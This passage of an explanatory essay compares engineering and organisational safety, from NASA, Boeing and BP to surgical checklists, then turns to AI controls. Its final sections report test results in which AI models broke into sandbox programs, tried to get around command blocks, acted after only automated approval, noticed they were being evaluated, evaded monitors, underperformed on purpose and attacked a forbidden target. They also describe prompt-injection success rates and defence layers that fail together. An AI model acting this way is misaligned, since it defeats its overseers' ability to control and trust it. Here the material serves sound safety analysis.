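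Vaughan helped write the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the chapter's conclusion is not independent support for her theory. But the history of foam loss and the requests for pictures are on record, whether or not her theory is right.

Of the two remedies that followed Challenger, the redesigned joint lasted better. It caused no accident in the shuttle's remaining 110 flights, whereas the safety staff had lost much of their influence within 17 years. This supports engineers who would rather change a design than a habit, because new managers inherited the better joint automatically but had to decide for themselves whether to listen to the safety office.

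### The Boeing 737 MAX

Design changes can also introduce hazards. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

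In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air jet wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157.

People at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem years earlier, according to a US House committee investigation. In 2012, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA staff did not learn of the change.

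Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds. It therefore counted pilots as a layer of protection, although Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. Boeing's simulator tests also omitted the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, which made the pilots' task look easier than it was.

Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as little different from older 737s. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety, although the tanker's version used two sensors.

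The regulator, the FAA, did not act in time either. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash came less than five months after the first. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time they show the nose too high.

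### What the expert panel found at Boeing

In 2020, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety management by an outside panel. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024. It draws on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of company documents.

Since the crashes, Boeing had created a board committee on safety, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and set up an online portal called Speak Up for reporting concerns. But employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. The manager who set an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's report, and employees did not consistently learn the outcome of their reports.

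The panel also examined technical review by the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect work on the FAA's behalf. In 2021, Boeing separated the office that administers this work from its design engineers, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But for some of the engineers who approve designs, the change existed only "on paper", and they still reported to their old supervisors. Company supervisors who controlled these engineers' pay and careers also helped assess their work for the FAA each year.

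Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of Boeing's annual bonus award for 2022. The company could report how many employees had completed its safety training, but did not measure what they had learned.

Human factors specialists, who study how people use machines, were once central to designing Boeing's cockpits. The panel described how reorganisation, downsizing and the move of the company's headquarters had reduced their influence. They might well have questioned how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS.

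The panel did not investigate the crashes, and it interviewed people years after Boeing designed MCAS, so its findings cannot establish that the same weaknesses caused the accidents. They are better evidence of how slowly an organisation changes, since some of the weaknesses remained five years after the crashes killed 346 people.

### Whether culture is a cause

The panel judged Boeing by a model from James Reason, who divided safety culture into five parts: reporting, just treatment of people who make mistakes, flexibility, learning and keeping people informed. Reason thought managers could "socially engineer" a safety culture by putting such parts together, although he expected it to emerge gradually from persistent, practical work. Boeing had adopted the same five parts but concentrated on reporting and just treatment, and many employees found the terms confusing.

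Kroll and colleagues think that managers cannot install culture. They follow the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey, who objected in 2009 that engineers treat culture like an operating system. In their view, culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the outcome still depends on whether the organisation has decided to bear the short-term cost. Boeing's difficulties fit this warning but do not refute Reason, because the company had been trying to build a safety culture for only a few years and had neglected three of the five parts he describes.

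The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that an organisation's structure and incentives create its culture. One of his main examples is the oil company BP, which had a refinery explosion at Texas City in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. BP's safety specialists had reported to local managers whom the company judged largely on commercial results. After the blowout, BP created a powerful central safety department with its own staff throughout the business. Hopkins recommends that companies first change who reports to whom and what earns a bonus, and he expects attitudes to follow.

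When Boeing reorganised, it changed its reporting lines but left pay and careers partly in the hands of the old supervisors, and working habits hardly changed. Hopkins could fairly argue that this doesn't count against him, because the structure that mattered to the engineers had stayed the same.

Silbey and Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch safety researcher, are also wary of how investigators use the word "culture". After an accident, investigators look for bad habits, find some and call them a weak culture. Companies without accidents may have the same habits, but nobody investigates them. If the accident is the main evidence that the culture was weak, blaming the culture for it explains nothing. The label can also shift attention from the executives who set budgets and deadlines to the attitudes of everyone else.

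Some of the evidence predates the accidents. In 2000, three years before the loss of Columbia, an independent team warned NASA not to accept risks merely because earlier flights had succeeded. The House committee found the Boeing engineer's question about the single sensor in a 2015 email. Because these warnings came before the accidents, the evidence from them is not circular, but it does not show how often organisations receive similar warnings and have no accident. To find out, researchers have to assess many organisations first and count their accidents afterwards, as some surveys of safety climate have done.

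Hopkins and Kroll et al. both rely heavily on senior leaders, who decide what to reward and which objections to treat as final. Kroll et al. think that companies will constrain themselves where failures threaten their own business, as downtime does for an online service. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they expect that regulators or other outsiders will have to impose the constraints.

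## What studies have measured

Researchers have studied whether organisational practice affects safety by comparing many workplaces, or by changing a practice and counting what happened next. They have mostly looked at workplace injuries and harm to hospital patients, which are common enough to count.

### Safety climate and injuries

Much of the evidence comes from employee surveys of safety climate. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of workers ranging from coal miners to hairdressers. It reported the results as correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that when one quantity is higher, the other tends to be lower, and zero means there is no such pattern. The correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.39 for work groups and whole organisations, but only −0.14 for individuals.

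If climate scores and injury counts both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that about 63 percent of groups with an above-average climate had below-average injuries, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. For individuals, the figure would be about 54 percent. These percentages are only a rough guide, because most people have no injuries in a given year and real counts therefore don't follow a bell curve.

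The link is probably stronger for groups because averaging removes a lot of noise. A person's answers depend partly on mood and temperament, and their injuries depend heavily on luck. But the group figure comes from only 421 groups, while the individual figure comes from more than 27,000 people.

Climate was more strongly correlated with safe behaviour, such as following procedures, at about 0.5. In most of those studies, employees rated both the climate and their own behaviour, so some of the correlation could come from people who think well of their employer and themselves. That doesn't seem to explain the link with injuries. Among groups, the link was stronger when researchers took injuries from medical or official records (−0.42) than when they asked the workers (−0.21), although only two samples used workers' own reports.

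### Injuries also change the answers

Poor management may cause injuries, but an injury may also lower employees' opinion of their managers. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, and Christian and colleagues acknowledged that this limits what they can conclude about cause.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from studies that counted injuries before it:

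| What researchers measured first | Level | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, then injuries | Groups | 11 | −0.24 |
| Injuries, then climate | Groups | 10 | −0.29 |
| Injuries, then climate | Individuals | 32 | −0.16 |

Among groups, past injuries predicted the survey answers at least as well as the answers predicted later injuries, though the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. In 42 of the 53 samples, the injuries happened before the survey, although most of the original researchers had treated them as a result of the safety climate. Beus and colleagues found only one study, of 49 workers, that surveyed individuals first and counted their injuries later.

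Even when the survey comes before the injuries, something else may explain both the answers and the injuries. Roofers are more likely than office workers to be hurt, whatever their managers do, and are also more likely to say that their work is dangerous. Many climate surveys ask how risky the job is, and Beus and colleagues found that such questions inflate the correlation between survey scores and injuries.

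Under-reporting may hide part of the link between safety climate and injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers at badly run sites hide more injuries, those sites look safer than they are, and the true link is stronger than the measured one.

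Climate scores also predicted injuries less well over longer periods. A good score describes the organisation at the time of the survey and may be a poor guide to it two years later, which matters for the claim that organisational practice determines whether safety lasts. The most dependable predictor of later injuries was whether employees thought that managers were committed to safety (−0.30). Employees' ratings of safety procedures and communication did not predict fewer injuries, though each was tested in only four samples.

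### Nuclear plants

Most of these studies counted cuts, falls and broken bones. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, looked instead at how well nuclear plants ran. In the summer of 2010, the US nuclear industry surveyed staff at 63 sites, 97 percent of those operating, and received 2,876 usable responses. Staff rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers, two of whom worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and one for an industry body, compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. These are some of the correlations:

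| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by staff errors | −0.36 | −0.22 (could be chance) |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 (could be chance) | −0.36 |
| Injuries that kept workers off normal duties | 0.01 (could be chance) | −0.25 (could be chance) |

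Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant. If there were no real links, about one in 20 would be significant by chance. But some links appeared in only one of the two years. For example, sites where staff rated their training highly had clearly fewer emergency shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but hardly any fewer in 2011 (−0.09).

An emergency shutdown, unlike an accident, usually means that something went wrong and the safeguard worked. The link with shutdowns suggests that better-run plants need their safeguards less often. Good practice could therefore make accidents rarer even if it had no effect on the safeguards.

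Impurities corrode pipes and other parts, and Morrow and colleagues used them as a sign of whether a plant was maintaining its systems. The 2011 correlation between impurities and the overall score was the strongest they found for that score. If safety equipment follows the same pattern, the minimum protection it provides is lower at plants where the culture is weaker.

These results cannot establish cause, as the researchers emphasise. For example, a plant with plenty of money could have both newer equipment and happier staff. The survey also took place in mid-2010, so some of that year's shutdowns came before it and may have influenced the answers. The evidence is still better than what was available before. According to an earlier review published by the NRC, evidence linking management and culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

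### Engineering compared with training and leadership

Managers can't tell from a correlation what would happen if they changed something. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies in which somebody had made a change, covering 120 interventions, with searches up to July 2015. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared workplaces that made a change with others that did not, and 54 tracked injuries over time. They published the review through the Campbell Collaboration, which sets standards for reviews of social policy. One of the reviewers, Frank Guldenmund, is wary of explaining accidents by culture.

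The studies varied too much to give a single figure for every type of intervention, so the overall comparison is largely in words:

| Type of intervention | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|
| Engineering controls, such as machine guards or removing a hazard | Larger than for other approaches, especially when workers do not have to choose to use them |
| Several measures across an organisation | Moderate to strong, especially when they include engineering |
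| Laws and regulations | Helpful, but smaller |
| Enforcement | Smaller still, but more consistent |
| Efforts to improve safety climate, such as training leaders to talk about safety | Modest, over short periods |
| Safety training and coaching for individuals | Weaker, and ineffective without other measures |
| Physical exercise programmes | None found |

This is good support for the hierarchy of controls, which ranks engineering above rules and human care. The advantage of devices that workers don't have to choose to use also fits the crash data on cars, where automatic braking helped much more than lane-departure warnings.

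Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation work better than attempts to change individuals, so their review does not show that organisations matter little. Managers also have to decide to buy a machine guard. The studies could not follow every guard for long enough to see whether anyone maintained it, so an organisation that installs good equipment and then neglects it could look successful in a short study.

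About a third of the studies were of high quality, a quarter were moderate, and the rest were low. The reviewers considered the evidence on safety climate, training and audits limited or insufficient. The modest effect of climate programmes may therefore reflect short, weak programmes as much as any limit on what a better climate could achieve. Newer reviews have not settled this. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), systematic reviews of this research remain few, narrow and uneven in quality.

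### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tested organisational practices on a larger scale than most industries. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and check that no sponge is missing.

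Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight countries, including the United States, India and Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

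Many health systems then adopted the checklist. In Ontario, the provincial government made hospitals publish how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, which performed more than 200,000 operations in those periods. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but both differences could be due to chance.

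The Ontario data are consistent with the checklist reducing deaths by up to about a fifth, or some 150 fewer deaths across the province in three months. The result therefore does not show that the checklist was useless, though it rules out a reduction close to half.

There are several plausible reasons for the difference:

- **Use.** Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but they were reporting on themselves. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that the likeliest explanation was that many teams had not really used it. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands.
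- **Support.** The eight hospitals in the first study had chosen to take part, and each had a local team to introduce the checklist. Many Ontario hospitals were responding to a government requirement.
- **Room for improvement.** In the first study, most of the fall in deaths was at hospitals in poorer countries. At those in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance.
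- **Study design.** Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the study would look like an effect of the checklist. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew that researchers were watching.

A randomised trial can deal with most of the last problem. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist, so departments still waiting could serve as a comparison. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, but the overall difference could have been due to chance.

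The checklist can evidently reduce complications when teams use it properly. The Ontario study measured what happens when a government tells every hospital to adopt it. For a regulator who wants to require good practice, that result is more useful than the results from eight volunteer hospitals.

### Catheter infections

Patients in intensive care often have a central venous catheter, a tube that delivers drugs into a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause an infection that may be fatal. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) reported on a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan.

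The programme tried to make sure that doctors followed five existing practices: washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding veins in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed. Hospitals put all the supplies on one cart, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step except in an emergency, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. The units also took part in a wider programme to improve their safety culture.

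The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months. This was a large drop for a set of mostly organisational changes, but the study had no comparison group.

The English health service copied the programme in 2009 under the name "Matching Michigan". Bion and colleagues (2013) reported on more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in groups at different times. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use. This matched Michigan's final rate, but those two numbers alone don't show that the programme caused the 60 percent fall.

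Units joined at different times, and infections were already falling in those that had not yet joined. The decline did not speed up after the training. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider fall in hospital infections, which the health service had been trying to reduce for years.

Mary Dixon-Woods and her colleagues observed English units during the programme and found that many changed little. Staff often thought they already had the problem under control and saw the programme as another government demand, whereas Michigan's programme had come from clinicians and a voluntary association of hospitals. The researchers also found that units differed in how they took blood samples and counted infections, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

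The English study can't show that the Michigan programme failed, because Michigan started with more infections and may have been improving more slowly before its programme began. A randomised trial suggests the approach can work. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) assigned 45 American intensive care units to start a similar programme immediately or several months later, and infections fell much further in the units that started first.

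The benefit of both the checklist and the catheter programme depended on what staff were already doing and whether they took the new practice seriously. A company that copies another's safety procedure may therefore not get the same result.

### Texas City

The studies of injuries and infections measured frequent harms, and a company can do well on such measures while still being close to a disaster.

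On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the level indicator showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Staff had reported the faulty indicator before the start-up. Liquid poured out of a stack that opened into the air, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary offices nearby and injured about 180 people. Nine months later, the Buncefield fuel depot exploded after a gauge and a separate switch both failed.

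In 2004, the refinery's recorded injury rate was the lowest in its history and about a third of the average for American refineries. Three workers died there that year, but their deaths barely affected the rate, which counts a death and a badly cut hand as one case each.

After the explosion, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker panel's 2007 report distinguishes personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as falls, cuts and strains, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. The panel concluded that BP had worked hard on personal safety but mistaken its falling injury rate for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

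A hypothetical example shows why the injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Suppose a refinery records 20 injuries a year, and neglected maintenance raises its annual chance of a major explosion from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. In 49 years out of 50, there is still no explosion, and the total stays at about 20. If managers meanwhile persuade everybody to hold the handrail on the stairs, injuries may fall to 15. The refinery would then report its lowest injury total yet, even though a major explosion had become ten times more likely.

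This may also explain why the survey scores of American nuclear plants were clearly linked to emergency shutdowns but not to worker injuries. Morrow and colleagues thought the injury rate was less relevant to safety culture than the other measures. Preventing falls takes different equipment and skills from running a reactor properly, so a plant can be good at one and bad at the other.

Employees at the Texas City refinery knew of dangers that the injury rate didn't reflect. The refinery's manager had hired the Telos Group, a consultancy, to survey and interview the workforce. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultants reported an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophic accident among workers. A survey can therefore give useful warning if it covers the right hazard and somebody acts on the answers. The Baker panel recommended that BP also track signs of trouble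 in its process equipment, such as overdue inspections, instead of waiting for injuries.

### Accidents too rare to count

Nobody can measure directly whether good organisational practice prevents nuclear meltdowns, because meltdowns are too rare. Suppose 50 well-run reactors each have a 1-in-20,000 chance of a meltdown per year, and 50 badly run ones each have a 1-in-10,000 chance. Researchers would need about 70 meltdowns to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

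Investigators have to rely on individual cases to study the effect of safety culture. For example, the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) names the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture in Japan as an important contributing factor. A case like this can show how a weakness led to an accident, but not how much a stronger culture would have reduced the risk.

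Researchers can also study smaller, more frequent events, as Morrow and colleagues did with emergency shutdowns. This works only if the small events share causes with the large ones. A study of explosions could count a stuck valve found during a test, for example, but not a sprained ankle in the car park. It is therefore safest to count events that could have led to the accident being studied, such as a failed alarm, a bypassed shutdown or a tank filled above its limit.

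Automated controls are easier to test than organisations, which may be part of the reason engineering has better evidence behind it. If a shutdown valve closes in 300 realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be about 95 percent confident, without waiting for an explosion, that it fails on fewer than one demand in 100. A company cannot run 300 realistic tests of whether its executives would halt a profitable project because an engineer was worried. Drills can show whether operators notice an alarm, but everybody in a drill knows that no money is at stake.

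The studies also provide little evidence on whether automated controls and organisational practice fail together. To find out, researchers would have to compare the test records of safety equipment at many plants with independent assessments of how those plants are run. The closest evidence so far is the link between survey scores and impurities at American nuclear plants.

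## What automated controls on AI systems can guarantee

An engineer who tests a shutdown valve 300 times can estimate with some confidence how often it will fail. AI companies test their automated controls far more often than that, but the results are harder to turn into a guarantee of how the controls will perform in use.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released in September 2026, has some of the most detailed figures. It compares Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran most of the tests, and several outside groups ran others.

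### Six kinds of control

| Control | What it acts on | What counts as a failure | Published result for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's own answers | The model helps with a harmful request | Refused 91.5 percent of hacking prompts written to defeat earlier models |
| Classifiers | Text going into or out of the model, or activity inside it | A harmful answer reaches the user | Together with refusal training, stopped 82.9 percent of dangerous biology requests |
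| Sandboxes and network limits | The files, programs and networks an agent can reach | The agent reaches something outside | Astra broke into 10 of 22 programs of the kind used in sandboxes |
| Permission systems | Single actions, such as a purchase | The action happens without valid approval | Unintended outcomes in 3.0 percent of deliberately difficult office tasks |
| Monitors | The record of an agent's actions and reasoning | The monitor misses misconduct, or notices too late | Caught every attack on a planted target, but under half of deliberate underperformance on coding tasks |
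| Automatic shutdown | The running task | The task carries on | No failure rate given |

Refusal training uses many examples to teach a model to decline harmful requests. This control is part of the same model that could do the harm, so nothing separates it from the hazard.

Classifiers are programs separate from the AI model they monitor. For Astra, fast classifiers flag conversations about biology or hacking and pass them to a slower model, which judges whether an answer is dangerous. The slower model checks only what the fast classifiers flag, so the two stages form a single layer of protection, and a dangerous answer gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage caught 95 percent of the dangerous answers that reached it, the two together would catch about 90 percent.

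SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's refusals and classifiers together. They blocked 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. They also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for Sol. The 17 percent of requests that should have been refused but got through were not all equally dangerous, since SecureBio noted when it tested Sol that the risk of such answers varies a good deal.

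A sandbox can work without anyone understanding what the agent inside it is trying to do, which makes it the closest of the six controls to an industrial interlock. To find where its sandboxes needed strengthening, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of 22 programs resembling those in its internal systems and asked it to break in. In real use, OpenAI puts further barriers around such programs, so Astra's 10 successes were not escapes.

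Some permission systems can block an action, while others only tell the agent to ask for approval. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model reviews certain commands and can block them. Sol tried to get around such a block in 5 percent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also gives its agents a written policy on when they must get the user's approval. The policy cut unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra, which had less room to improve.

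A written policy depends on the agent's restraint. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. Astra often asked for permission before acting outside the exercise, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

Astra's monitor reads the agent's actions together with its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. If the monitor detects something serious, it can automatically pause or end the conversation, though not on every product interface. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent.

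Stopping an AI system is not always safe. University of York safety researchers note that a self-driving car may need only tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port. Ending a chat harms nobody, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them unusable.

### Why companies need them

Human reviewers could not do this work. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and each took a person five minutes to review, the company would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers, and they would often finish after the agent had acted. One of Astra's classifiers monitors activity inside the model while it generates an answer. If that activity looks dangerous, the system holds back the rest of the answer until a separate check is complete.

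Software controls avoid the lapses in attention that human monitors can have when little is happening, and a company can improve them for all its users at once. Refusals improved a great deal between Sol and Astra. Sol refused 59 percent of the hacking prompts in the table. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers generated the prompts to defeat older models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's refusals were not just a result of training against the same attackers.

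These are large benefits, and a company that removed its controls because they were imperfect would be much less safe. But the controls differ from an industrial interlock in ways that make it hard to say how much safety they guarantee.

### No agreed failure rate

Designers of critical systems begin with a failure rate that the system must not exceed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of civil aircraft, where no catastrophic failure should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, and no single fault may cause one. They found nothing similar in the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined, none of which mentioned defence in depth or the use of different kinds of safeguard. Developers mostly tested the model by attacking it and then adjusted it. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

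That criticism is now partly out of date, since AI companies do use several layers. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a review from October 2026, found plenty of advice to add layers and no estimate of what each layer is worth.

Results can also differ widely between tests. Sol gave safe responses to 94.3 percent of the most severe biology prompts in one of OpenAI's tests, but to only 10.3 percent in another, where automated attackers wrote the prompts. Both tests measured the model without its classifiers. Neither figure is a probability of failure on demand, because nobody knows what mix of ordinary users, careless users and skilled attackers the model will meet.

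A control that meets the strictest industrial safety level fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, but that could still mean nearly 100 failures in a million demands.

### Users and models adapt

People look for ways past a filter, and they can keep trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often malicious instructions hidden in outside material could redirect an agent. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios against Astra and 27 percent against Sol. In OpenAI's test of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of individual attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries.

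Attackers can also share what they find. An attack that works on one copy of a model will usually work on the others until the company fixes it, so the failure rate can jump from almost zero to almost one for anyone who knows the attack. OpenAI expects some widely reusable attacks to exist for any model of this type, and tries to make them hard to find. Four private testing firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it then took steps to block.

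A control can become weaker simply because the model becomes more capable. Sol broke into one of the 22 sandbox programs, and Astra broke into 10 of the same 22. A company's sandbox test results from last year's model would no longer apply to a more capable one, even if its engineers had maintained the sandbox perfectly.

An AI model, unlike a valve, may recognise that it is being tested, and this may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. AISI could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected its actions. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave worse in real use than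 in tests, or it might behave better if it misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real.

### Whether the layers fail together

Because individual controls are imperfect, developers usually combine them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described developers adding safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards, so that one failure would do less harm. The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, February 2026) illustrates this approach with a Swiss cheese diagram, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

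The benefit of the extra layers depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent safeguards would all fail only once in 10 billion times. If the safeguards all shared a weakness, that figure could be meaningless.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises a test of seven defences around one openly available model, including text filters, a classifier and two probes that read the model's internal activity. In all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, the two defences tended to fail on the same attacks. The correlations between their failures ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, where zero would mean the failures were unrelated. All the layers together also let through more attacks than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

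Most of the association disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the layers seem to have failed together mainly because some attacks are hard for every defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar result for two probes that read the same network at different depths. Their failures had a correlation of 0.646, only 0.026 above the study's baseline.

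An example with invented numbers shows why difficulty matters. Suppose two filters each miss 1 percent of easy attacks and 50 percent of hard ones, and that one attack in 10 is hard. Each filter misses 5.9 percent overall, so multiplying the two rates would give 0.35 percent of attacks passing both. The true figure is 2.5 percent, about seven times as many. The same arithmetic applies to a plant whose safeguards all get worse in bad years. An attacker who has learned which attacks are hard will use only those, and a quarter of them will pass both filters.

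When one AI model guards another, the two may also make the same mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack* cites research in which models that shared more mistakes were worse at overseeing each other. It also cites a finding that when two models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Using a monitor from another company may therefore help less than adding a second valve from another manufacturer. In many of its monitoring tests, OpenAI used one of its own models, Sol, to check another, Astra.

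OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. This should remove some shared causes of failure, but some requests will still be hard for both to judge. A layer that does not depend on the request's wording, such as a network block, is more promising, because a disguised request may fool both the model and a text filter. Companies can also test all the layers at once, as SecureBio did. Its 82.9 percent figure does not assume that the layers fail independently, because it already accounts for the requests on which every layer failed.

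### Astra became harder to monitor

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced in *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability" was lower than Sol's. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what a model has done, and why, from the available evidence.

Much of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra also needs less written reasoning to solve problems. AISI estimated that, without any, Astra had a 50 percent chance of solving competition maths problems with a difficulty of about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes. In OpenAI's tests with reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent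 for Sol.

When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes evaded even the company's own monitors. Monitors that saw actions as well as reasoning did much better, and a sensitive one caught almost all sabotage. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from actions alone, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that lacks the ability to succeed.

OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors and made no claim about how well it can be monitored overall.

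One of the main measures of Astra's better behaviour is subject to the monitoring problem. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The monitor judged misconduct from the model's reasoning, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better where misconduct showed in its actions. In a set of very hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked a planted, forbidden target 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did.

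OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was, which makes the limit easier to move than an error budget.

Competition could also make models' reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that Astra's design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the company's chief scientist in a reply that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong,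 predicts that within a year, reading a model's reasoning will very probably no longer serve its current purpose.

### Why "guardrail" is a misleading word

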